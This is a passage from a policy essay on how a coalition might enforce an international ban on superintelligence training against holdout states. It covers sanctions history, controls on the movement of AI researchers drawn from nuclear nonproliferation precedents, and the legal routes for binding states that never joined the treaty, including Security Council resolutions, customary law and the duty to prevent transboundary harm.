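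By then North Korea had tested six nuclear devices and a missile that could probably reach the United States. Chinese enforcement slackened because Beijing worried more about a collapse on its border than about North Korea's weapons. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions. In March 2024, while buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that had documented violations since 2009. The sanctions remain in force on paper. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN authority.

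North Korea also gets money that sanctions do not reach. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. At $34,000 each, that would buy about 44,000 H100 chips if North Korea could find a seller. Restricting a state like this one's access to chips therefore matters much more than restricting its money.

### India

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor Canada had supplied for civilian use. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting to agree on common export rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which adopted its rule on full inspections in 1992.

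The rules left India short of uranium and foreign technology, but it built its own reactors and kept the option of building weapons. It tested five more devices in May 1998. The United States then cut off most aid, arms sales and government-backed loans, as its own law required. Pakistan knew it would face the same penalties and tested its own devices two weeks later.

The sanctions soon weakened. Congress amended the law the same year because, as Hufbauer notes, it would have blocked contracts for American farmers and other businesses. President Bush lifted most of the remaining sanctions in September 2001, when he wanted both countries' help after the attacks on New York and Washington.

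To win its 2008 exemption from the suppliers' rules, India promised to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors and to continue its pause in nuclear testing. It kept its weapons and left the other reactors uninspected. By then the United States saw India as a large market and a counterweight to China.

Export rules therefore lasted much longer than sanctions did, although neither lasted indefinitely against a country as large and useful as India. A coalition might be tempted to offer a similar bargain to a state that had trained a forbidden model, letting it keep the model if it accepted inspections. MIRI's reasoning implies that this bargain would be unacceptable if the model were a superintelligence, even though the world could tolerate India's nuclear weapons.

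### Whether sanctions could work in time

Hufbauer and colleagues found that successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average. An AI programme could move much faster:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s exceed the MIRI draft's training limit | 1 month |
| Mistral's site near Paris completes a run of 10^26 FLOP | 3 months |
| A Chinese company catches up after an American pause | About 6 months |
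| The next country catches up after a joint pause | About 2 years |
| North Korea goes from leaving the NPT to its first test | Under 4 years |
| Average successful sanctions, all goals | 4.4 years |
| Average successful sanctions to weaken a military | 6.2 years |
| The UN goes from North Korea's exit to broad trade bans | 13 years |

The comparison slightly understates how well sanctions could work, because catching up with today's best models is not the same as building superintelligence. If building it takes another decade, sanctions would have time to work, but a coalition could not know this when the programme began.

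Sanctions would also be unlikely to bankrupt the programme. Excluding Iraq, where the damage was extreme, successful sanctions cost the target 3.3% of its national income on average, and failed ones cost 1.6%. In a trillion-dollar economy, roughly the size of Saudi Arabia's, a 3.3% loss is $33 billion. The 10,000 H100s needed for a serious project cost about 1% of that loss, so a government could protect the project's budget while everyone else became poorer. General economic pressure would therefore have to stop the programme by changing the government's mind, which is slow.

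Measures that directly disrupt the work could act much faster. Cloud companies could close the programme's accounts within hours, and suppliers could stop sending engineers and parts the same day. Neither step would switch off chips that the holdout already owned. If it had enough chips to finish its training run, sanctions would mostly punish the holdout rather than prevent the run.

### Costs to civilians and to coalition members

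The broadest sanctions fall hardest on people who have no say in what their government does. From 1990 the UN banned nearly all trade with Iraq, and the economy collapsed. UNICEF estimated in 1999 that about 500,000 more young children had died than if earlier trends had continued. Later surveys found no such rise, and Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the data. Even so, the hardship was severe enough that the UN let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine.

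Other estimates suggest that the harm is widespread. Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot studied 152 countries and estimated in 2025 that sanctions imposed without the UN cause about 564,000 deaths a year. They found no clear effect for UN sanctions. The number is very uncertain because the effects of sanctions are hard to separate from those of the wars and bad governments that often prompt them, but even a tenth as many deaths would be a serious harm.

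Sanctions would also hurt coalition members. Those that stopped buying Saudi oil would face higher prices, and cutting off Taiwan would deprive members of most of their new chips. France would be especially hard to sanction. The European Union needs unanimity to impose sanctions, so France could veto any against itself, and German companies could hardly stop trading with their neighbour.

Members would not share these costs equally, which makes uneven enforcement likely. Yalcin and colleagues found that the sanctions on Russia reduced trade much more for some EU members, such as Sweden and Poland, than for others, such as Malta and Latvia. Sabatini and Isard (2025) describe how hard it is for governments and companies to coordinate sanctions across countries, and even across departments of one government. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas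 pipeline. Allied governments told their companies to go ahead, and he dropped the restrictions within months.

### What to prepare in advance

If a coalition discussed penalties only after discovering a programme, it would probably be too late. Article XI of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues gives a party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, after which the Executive Council can "call for sanctions". But the process covers only parties, and the article doesn't specify the sanctions. The draft would need a version for states outside the treaty, with a published list of penalties and a date for each.

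The trigger for sanctions should be something members can observe, such as an announced training run above the limit, or a refusal to explain a new data centre within a week. Sanctions could then start automatically unless the UN Security Council voted to stop them, much as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed UN sanctions to return. If sanctions needed a vote to start, the United States or China could veto them to protect a friendly holdout, as Russia has protected North Korea. The body that monitors violations should have a permanent mandate, so that no single government can end it by blocking a renewal.

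Members would have to pass sanctions laws beforehand. The American laws of the 1970s made threats believable partly by leaving presidents less freedom to ignore them. India's case suggests such laws should exempt food and medicine from the start and limit later exemptions for exporters. A shared fund could compensate the members and industries that lost the most trade. Hufbauer and colleagues say governments usually neglect such compensation.

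Officials could also do much of the investigative work early. For each capable outsider, they could identify the companies that import its chips, the banks that pay for them and the foreign firms that maintain its data centres. Otherwise a target could spend months moving its money and setting up new companies while members argued over whom to sanction.

Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to impose sanctions at full strength immediately, because gradual pressure gives the target time to adapt and find helpers. Their data offer some support, since successful sanctions were usually costlier and shorter. But easy cases also tend to end quickly, so speed may not have caused the success. A Tufts University comparison of the Iraqi and Iranian cases found that crippling costs alone produced no observable concessions, and warns against maximising pain at the expense of every other goal.

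For an AI programme, the coalition could combine the two approaches. On the first day, it could cut off chips, parts and cloud computing and freeze the bank accounts of everyone involved, then impose a wider embargo only if the government kept going. It should publish the terms for relief at the same time as the first sanctions, because a government with no quick and certain way out of them would have one more reason to complete the programme. If the government stopped training and let inspectors disable its largest clusters, members might restore its banking access within days and most of its trade within weeks.

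## Controlling the movement of AI researchers

A government that cannot buy a frontier model can still try to hire people who know how to make one, and it may not need many. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in April 2023 and released their first model that September. A holdout with plenty of chips but few experts might gain more from a team like that than from more chips.

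### How many people matter

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They started from a total of 2,708 contributors named in the announcements or technical reports for six models, ranging from 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. They then rounded up generously because Anthropic and xAI don't publish such lists. The companies have presumably hired more people since then, and former employees count too.

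They also say that a much smaller group, probably numbering in the hundreds, is critical. The evidence for this is thinner, mainly a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. Luan was talking about whom he would put in charge, but a large training run also needs engineers who can keep thousands of chips working.

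Beyond these groups, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some basic technical knowledge. A coalition could track 5,000 people individually, but could hardly do so for 70,000.

### What travels only with people

A holdout can read published papers and copy public code without hiring anyone. But it can't get tacit knowledge that way, meaning skill that people can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nuclear weapons designers at two American laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, for a 1995 study reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. The designers had programs of up to a million lines for simulating an explosion, but they still needed judgement to know when to trust the results. They considered a prediction pretty good if it came within 25% of the actual yield. One designer tried to write a secret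 textbook of what he knew and gave up. A newcomer with the right physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers.

A bomb's design leaves out some of the skills needed to build it, as the Soviet Union found. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists trying to copy it still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Missing skills explain only part of the delay, because producing the plutonium was a huge task in itself.

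Livermore had trouble too, even though it could read all of Los Alamos's secrets when it opened in 1952. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, by the historian Michael Dennis, recounts that Livermore's first two tests failed, partly because the lab was trying unfamiliar designs. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but probably won't stop it. Even this conclusion may partly reflect the weapons designers' own interests, since some of them were arguing against a ban on nuclear testing when they stressed how much they relied on experience.

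AI engineers need judgement as well. When Meta trained a model with 175 billion parameters in 2021–22, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months, and they changed settings when training became unstable. But Meta published the engineers' logbook, which suggests that AI engineers can write down more of what they know than bomb designers could. They can also try an idea on a small model within hours. A holdout should therefore be able to rebuild AI skills faster than the Soviet Union rebuilt weapons skills.

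Experience matters most to a holdout short of chips. With 10,000 H100s, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes most of a year, and a bad decision at the start could waste the whole run. Engineers reduce this risk by saving their progress and testing settings on small models first, but they need experience to judge which small-model results to trust.

### From paid work to prison

A coalition could use several measures to keep researchers from helping a holdout. The table starts with the mildest.

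| Measure | What it means for an engineer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paid safe work | The coalition funds her job in permitted research | A holdout can offer more |
| Duty not to assist | She can live anywhere but can't help with forbidden work | Hard to check abroad |
| Licence | She needs approval for certain foreign jobs | Employers can disguise the work |
| Travel notice | She reports foreign trips in advance | She can lie about the purpose |
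| Exit ban | She can't leave the country | She can still help remotely |
| Prosecution on return | She faces arrest if she has helped | She may never return |

Articles VIII and IX of the MIRI draft rely mostly on a duty not to assist prohibited research. The draft's technical body would sort restricted research into controlled work, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited work. The duty covers teaching and publishing as well as supplying money and chips. Each party would also need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations.

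American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. In an interview, a British engineer might have to answer a Chinese official's questions about unpublished methods, and the official might be more interested in learning them than in enforcing the ban. Her own government could supervise the interview, which would help prevent misconduct, but the official would still remember any methods she described.

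The draft does not require researchers to give notice of travel or hold job licences, and it does not ban them from leaving. The MIRI Technical Governance Team says that researchers should be discouraged from travelling to rogue states, and that anyone who moves to a non-party to do dangerous research should still risk arrest. It describes the duty not to assist as applying to people wherever they go. Article VIII is less clear, because it requires each party to prevent prohibited research by anyone "within its jurisdiction" without saying whether this includes citizens abroad. To settle this, negotiators could copy the clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention that requires each party to apply its criminal law to its nationals anywhere in the world.

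### Paying former Soviet weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that its unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries like Iran. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, founded in 1992 and operating from 1994, paid these scientists to do civilian research instead. It has funded more than 2,700 projects, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. The grants were often modest, and an American scientist quoted in Physics Today's *US research grants are critical to former Soviet weapons scientists* said they were meant to keep recipients from becoming desperate.

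Carrigan (2007) notes in *Learning to build the bomb* that the mass exodus to rogue states never happened, but it is hard to say how much the grants helped prevent it. In a survey described in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, 21% of Russian scientists were likely to consider moving to a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Ball and Gerber found in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* that those with Western grants were significantly less willing. This is encouraging, but considering a move is very different from making one, and scientists who win grants may have better prospects at home even without the grants.

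Some of the money probably went to people who were never going to leave. According to the Lincoln Daily News (2011), laboratory officials told the investigative arm of the US Congress that there was little danger of scientists moving to countries of concern, and that the grants had mostly stopped them from emigrating to rich countries. In a sample of projects under a similar American programme, more than half of the scientists had not claimed any weapons experience. The programmes also seem to have missed at least one expert. Dennis describes reports that Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist, taught Iranians to make fast-acting detonators, though Danilenko said he had only worked on industrial diamonds.

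Paying AI researchers would be affordable. Giving all 5,000 technical staff $1 million a year would cost $5 billion, less than 1% of what American technology companies are spending on computing this year. But a holdout could offer 50 of them $20 million each for $1 billion in total, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Many AI researchers are already rich, unlike the Soviet scientists, and might care more about interesting work than salary. Funded jobs would probably keep most researchers at home but not stop a wealthy government from hiring a small team.

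### Students who go home

Carrigan argues that Western governments focused on weapons experts who might go to work for other countries, when they should have watched the scientists those countries sent abroad to train. Countries that built nuclear weapons, or came close, rarely recruited foreign experts for important work. They sent their own scientists abroad to learn and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and one of them later ran South Africa's atomic energy board. While the United States was paying Russian scientists to stay in Russia, Russia was training hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites.

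Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, did the most damage this way. In 1972 he began working for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He copied the designs and went home in late 1975 to run Pakistan's enrichment programme. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network with suppliers in more than a dozen countries.

Libya ordered about 10,000 centrifuges from Khan but never got a working enrichment plant. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the bomb-making equipment Khan offered, since the necessary skills were in Pakistan. Even Pakistan still had to learn how to build a bomb after China reportedly gave it a design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982.

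A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the conviction because he had not received a proper summons. He confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. The government never let foreign investigators question him. An exit ban on Dutch engineers would not have stopped Khan, because he was a Pakistani returning home.

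AI companies employ many foreigners, so a coalition would face the same problem on a larger scale. The draft's ban on teaching would stop universities in member states from training new specialists in prohibited methods, but it would not affect a citizen of a holdout state who has already spent five years at a leading company.

### The American rule on helping Chinese chipmakers

Under the export controls of October 2022, US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, as well as anyone physically in the United States, need a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even if no American product is involved. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

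Many people had to choose quickly between keeping their jobs and avoiding legal risk. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. The rule also helps explain why American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of Chinese plants so fast, since companies with a lot to lose tend to interpret such rules cautiously.

The rule has gaps, though. An engineer with only a Dutch or Korean passport can take a job that an American has to refuse. An American can also change nationality, as Gerald Yin, founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, did when he became a Chinese citizen again. If every member of a coalition adopted the same rule, people couldn't avoid it by switching citizenship from one member to another, but a holdout could still offer them its own.

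### China's travel limits

China has gone much further, although it aims to protect its AI industry rather than to prevent superintelligence. In early 2025, officials warned leading AI researchers and executives not to visit the United States. They feared that the travellers might reveal secrets or be detained as bargaining chips, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*.

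The warnings later became rules. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* relays a May 2026 Bloomberg report that people on strategically important projects at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to go abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* explains that officials chose them by their importance to China's AI ambitions, not just by employer or rank. By late September, the limits also covered their spouses and children, and even short private trips needed Beijing's approval, according to *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor.

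Two other sets of rules reinforce the approvals. Investment rules that took effect on 1 July restrict companies from sending technical staff to work abroad. Border rules that took effect on 15 September let the authorities stop people from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial security. A citizen who commits crimes overseas that endanger national security can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after returning, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The government says ordinary travellers need not worry.

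No public figures show how many people these limits cover or whether the limits have kept any expertise in China. The limits do show that China, one of the two states meant to lead the coalition, could impose strict controls quickly. Democracies would find this harder, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues that they should rely on funding and carefully designed security rules instead. Restraint is also practical, because if engineers expect an exit ban, those who most want to keep working on frontier AI will leave while governments are still negotiating.

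### The right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A government can restrict this right only by law, and only when necessary for a purpose such as national security. The UN committee that interprets the covenant said in 1999 that restrictions must be proportionate and the least intrusive that would work. The United States is a party to the covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

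The legality test requires a published law with clear criteria, so that people know whether it covers them and can challenge a decision. A licence for named types of work could pass. China's approval list probably would not, because the government has not said which jobs or skills put someone on it.

The necessity test is harder to meet for exit bans. The UN committee says a government can't keep people in the country merely because they know state secrets. In 2006 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for refusing a passport to a former rocket engineer for years after he had left his job. One of its reasons was that people can pass on secrets without travelling. This reason applies even more to AI, since an engineer can advise a foreign laboratory by video call or operate its computers from home.

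A court would ask whether stopping a particular researcher would reduce the risk of human extinction, and it would want evidence that she intended to do forbidden work, though MIRI's supporters could argue that almost any restriction is proportionate to that risk. An exit ban on all 5,000 technical staff would almost certainly fail the court's test, but a ban of a few weeks on one person might pass if there were strong evidence and a judge approved it. The covenant also allows governments to suspend Article 12 during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but it would be hard to argue that such an emergency had lasted throughout a ban of several decades.

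Neither funded jobs nor a duty not to assist restricts where people go, though the duty does restrict what they do. These measures mainly raise questions about free speech, because the draft's duty covers teaching and publishing.

### An engineer with a job offer

Suppose an American engineer used to run pre-training at a company that has since closed its frontier programme. She now works on medical AI with coalition funding. A state-owned company in a holdout state with 10,000 H100s offers her $20 million a year to build what it calls a language model for schools.

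Under a licensing rule, she would send the contract to the national agency. The agency would check what chips the company has and whom else it has hired. A model for schools needs neither 10,000 H100s nor an engineer paid $20 million, so the agency would probably refuse. She could appeal, and she could still visit the country or take an unrelated job there. If the company did want a small teaching model, it could offer a narrower contract and let the agency interview her regularly.

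Suppose a researcher resigns and books a one-way flight abroad. If investigators find that she has copied confidential training code, a judge might hold her passport for 30 days while prosecutors prepare charges. Without such evidence, the government should let her leave and warn her in writing what would happen if she took part in forbidden training.

Once a researcher was working in a holdout state, the US government could freeze her American bank accounts and ask other member states to arrest her if she visited. That threat would be serious if most countries had joined, but it would also give her a reason never to leave the holdout. Prosecutors should therefore offer a much lighter sentence if she quits early and reports what she has seen. Article X of the draft already promises asylum and protection from retaliation to people who expose violations.

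If she were a citizen of the holdout, the United States would have fewer options. Article 12 protects her right to leave and her right to enter her own country, and once she was there, her government would be unlikely to extradite her. The best approach would be to offer her and her family permanent residence and a good job before she decided whether to go. Congress did something similar in 1992, when it made up to 750 visas available to former Soviet weapons scientists. The same offer could attract researchers already working for the holdout.

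### When AI does more of the research

AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, so a holdout may need fewer human experts than these precedents suggest. Dennis describes a similar change with PCR, a method of copying DNA. Laboratories once depended on a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now they can buy a machine that does it.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing AI systems did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much through their own work. That judgement has quickly become outdated. However, a holdout that had not stolen a leading company's internal model would have to use weaker, downloadable ones. Those models would not contain the companies' unpublished methods, which a former employee might know.

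Experienced people could also become more valuable for a while. If a few engineers can direct thousands of AI agents, a holdout that hires ten such engineers gets much more than ten people's work. This is a reason to concentrate licences and interviews on the few hundred people who know how to run a frontier project, rather than on everyone who has worked at an AI company.

The controls should expire after perhaps five years unless governments can show they are still needed. They may become less useful as researchers' skills fade without practice, though funded jobs in neighbouring fields would slow this, and as the models available to a holdout improve. If a downloaded model can eventually run a whole research programme, restricting engineers' travel will make little difference, and the coalition will have to rely on controlling chips.

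## Finding legal authority over states that never agreed

A coalition can refuse to sell chips to a holdout, but it can't legally oblige the holdout to stop training. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates no duties for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that the outside state must accept a duty expressly and in writing. If Saudi Arabia never joined the ban, a training run of 10^26 FLOP in Riyadh would not violate it.

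A state can consent to less than full membership. A government that dislikes the coalition's council could accept only the training limit through an exchange of letters, and the coalition could require such a letter before any large chip sale. Even before ratification, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a state that has signed a treaty not to defeat its purpose until it makes clear that it won't join. A signatory that began a forbidden training run while its parliament was still debating the ban would probably violate this duty. But it could end the duty by sending a letter declaring that it won't join, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

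The MIRI draft claims more than the consent rule allows. In Article XII, the parties agree that properly conducted Protective Actions do not count as aggression. This would stop parties from complaining about each other's Protective Actions, but a state that never joined would keep all its legal claims. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, the drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law. A coalition would need some authority besides its own treaty to give orders to a holdout.

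### Orders from the Security Council

When they joined the UN, all 193 member states promised under its Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council can therefore bind a state that has rejected a particular treaty.

The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004) explains how they work. Once the Council decides under Article 39 that something threatens the peace, it can order measures such as sanctions under Article 41, or military action under Article 42 if those measures would not be enough. These decisions override a state's other international obligations. Each needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain.

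For decades the Council used these powers only in particular conflicts. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, dates the change to Resolution 1373, which imposed general duties on every state to fight terrorism. The Council adopted it 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) did something similar for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. President Bush asked for it in September 2003. The five permanent members then discussed an American draft among themselves for months, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*, before the whole Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004. A coalition could adapt its main duties to AI:

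| What Resolution 1540 requires of all states | Possible AI version |
|---|---|
| Give no support to non-state actors seeking these weapons | Give no money, chips or premises to private developers who exceed the training limit |
| Outlaw such activity and its financing | Make it a crime to run or pay for a forbidden training run |
| Account for and protect related materials | Register and guard large chip clusters |
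| Control exports, transit and re-exports | License chip sales, resales and large cloud rentals |
| Report to a committee of the Council | Report on new laws and registered clusters |

This would work best on countries that might host a foreign laboratory out of indifference, since they would have to pass laws against it whether or not they had joined the ban. It would do much less about a government's own programme, because a holdout could put its laboratory outside the resolution by authorising it. The resolution defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which, as Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out, includes ordinary companies that lack the necessary government authorisation.

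Pakistan held one of the Council's elected seats in 2004 and won concessions in exchange for its support, as the official record of the vote shows (UN Security Council, *4956th meeting*, 2004). The sponsors revised the text three times and made clear that no state would have to join a treaty. They also added the word "henceforth", which Pakistan took to mean that the resolution would not apply to past events. Khan had confessed to selling centrifuge technology less than three months earlier. Pakistan's ambassador then ruled out any inspection of its nuclear sites. The resolution therefore required India, Pakistan and Israel to control their exports and companies, but not to give up their weapons.

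The Council can also give orders to a single government. In 2006 it required Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which the NPT does not forbid. It also ordered North Korea, which had left the NPT, to abandon its nuclear weapons. It could likewise order a holdout to stop a training run and admit inspectors. Neither country obeyed, so such an order mainly gives other states a legal basis for acting. Resolution 1540 did not authorise enforcement, and Britain assured worried delegations that enforcement would need a new decision.

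### Whether 15 states may legislate for the rest

India, which was not on the Council in 2004, objected that the Council was taking on legislative powers that could upset its balance with the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote. Pakistan voted for the resolution but insisted that the Council "cannot legislate for the world".

Daniel Joyner made the legal case against the resolution in *Non-proliferation Law and the United Nations System* (2007). Article 26 of the Charter gives the Council the limited role of drawing up plans for regulating weapons and submitting them to the UN's members. Joyner argues that the Council used its enforcement powers to take over lawmaking that it should have shared with those members. Asada (2007) is more sympathetic in *WMD Terrorism and Security Council Resolution 1540*, noting that treaties on these weapons had mainly aimed to stop states from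 acquiring them, and that nobody could guarantee a new treaty in time to deal with a new kind of terrorism.

Both arguments apply to AI. A treaty as slow as the Kyoto Protocol would come too late, which supports Asada's argument. But a limit on AI training would restrict a large, legal industry, so governments would have more reason to want a say than they did over nerve agents.

A holdout would have trouble getting a court to strike down a Security Council resolution. Lawyers dispute whether any court can review the Council's decisions, and Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that states must treat a resolution as valid unless the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, takes up the question. But governments that resent a resolution can neglect it. In Resolution 1540, the Council asked states for a first report within six months, and some had still not sent one after ten years.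 The sponsors had at least held an open meeting where more than 30 states outside the Council could comment, and a coalition seeking a ban should do the same.

The Council would also have to decide, under Article 39 of the Charter, that forbidden AI training threatens the peace. The Charter does not define such a threat. In 2014 the Council applied the term to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, so a threat does not require an aggressor. *Aware but Unwired*, a report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, finds that the implications of AI for Article 39 are still underdeveloped. This seems a minor obstacle, because a Council that believed superintelligence could kill everyone would readily call it a threat to the peace.

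### Who would use a veto

The Security Council first held a formal meeting on AI in July 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). It first met specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, on 23 September 2026. France called that meeting and argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to get, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

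The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, disagreed, saying that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026) in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*. Xinhua reporters 尚 and 谭 (2026) write in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that Russia wanted each country to decide on its own controls, and that China called for cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails.

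In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked the Council for common baselines for frontier AI and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His request falls well short of a ban, and the United States would probably veto anything stronger today.

If the United States and China led the coalition, they would presumably sponsor the Security Council resolution, and the remaining vetoes would belong to Russia, France and Britain. Any of the three could block measures against itself, because permanent members may vote on Chapter VII measures even when they are the target. Pakistan's ambassador complained in 2004 that the Council cannot enforce obligations on five nuclear powers that hold vetoes.

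Permanent members of the Security Council can also use their vetoes to protect allies and business partners. Russia has used its veto to help North Korea, and French company Mistral's partnership with Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN could give France a reason to weaken a resolution against Saudi Arabia. The coalition should therefore settle terms with all three governments before it needs their votes.

### When common practice becomes law

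A state can also acquire duties through custom. Article 38 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* recognises that a treaty rule can become binding on states outside the treaty this way. For that to happen, states must generally follow the rule because they believe the law requires it.

In 1969 the ICJ rejected a claim by Denmark and the Netherlands that a treaty rule for dividing the seabed bound West Germany, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. The court said a customary rule could form quickly, but only if state practice was extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests the rule specially affected.

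For a superintelligence ban, the specially affected states would be the ones with large numbers of chips. If 150 countries without frontier developers observed the training limit, this would prove little, because they would not have exceeded it anyway. Compliance by treaty parties is also weak evidence, since the treaty already requires it. The best evidence would be a state outside the treaty that could exceed the limit but stayed below it and said that the law required this.

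A state that openly objects while a customary rule is forming, and keeps objecting, is exempt from it. Lawyers call such a state a persistent objector. In 1951, in a fishing dispute between Britain and Norway, the ICJ found that a supposed ten-mile limit on the width of bays could not bind Norway in any case, because Norway had always opposed it.

The nuclear powers have used the same tactic against the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In 2018 all five permanent members of the UN Security Council jointly rejected any claim that the treaty contributes to customary law. A country planning to stay outside a superintelligence ban could easily issue a similar statement every year. The exemption for persistent objectors makes custom least useful against a determined holdout, though custom might still bind governments that had not objected. Custom would also continue to bind a state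 that left the treaty, because Article 43 of the Vienna Convention preserves duties that exist independently of a treaty.

Peremptory norms bind even states that object to them. These are the small group of rules from which no state may depart, such as the bans on genocide and slavery. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded in 2022 that a rule qualifies only if a very large and representative majority of states accepts it as peremptory. A single holdout could not block a ban on superintelligence from qualifying, but the ban is far from having that much support. Half a century after Hiroshima, the ICJ could not find even an ordinary customary ban on nuclear weapons as such. The General Assembly had condemned the weapons many times, but too many states had voted against those resolutions or abstained for them to establish a ban.

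### The duty to prevent harm abroad

Every state already has a duty not to let activities on its territory seriously harm other countries. The classic case concerned a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. A tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 it ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also set rules for how the smelter had to operate.

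The ICJ extended this reasoning to climate change in a unanimous opinion in July 2025. It found that customary law requires states to use all means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate, even if they have not joined the climate treaties. A state outside the treaties may be meeting this duty if it cooperates with the members in the way a member would. If it doesn't, it has the full burden of showing that its policies comply with customary law.

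A coalition would want courts to treat AI the same way. If most states had joined the ban, a holdout would then have to show that its precautions were adequate, instead of the coalition having to prove that they weren't. The analogy is far from certain, because the opinion is advisory and concerns the environment. It also relies on decades of measurements and a broad scientific consensus, and nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence.

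The duty can apply before any damage occurs. The ICJ considers how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and it does not accept scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay when the damage could be serious or irreversible. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on transboundary harm, which are not binding, expressly cover a low probability of disastrous harm. A 10% chance of human extinction would easily qualify, but a holdout state would dispute that estimate.

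Under the Commission's articles, a government must assess a risky project, decide whether to authorise it, and notify and consult the states it might harm. A court can enforce some of these steps before a disaster happens. In 2015 the ICJ ruled that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental impact of a road along its border with Nicaragua before building it, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm.

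But the articles give neighbouring states no veto. A holdout could publish an assessment, listen to the coalition's objections and start training anyway. The coalition would then have to show that the project was too dangerous for any responsible government to allow, and courts would probably be reluctant to decide that while experts disagreed.

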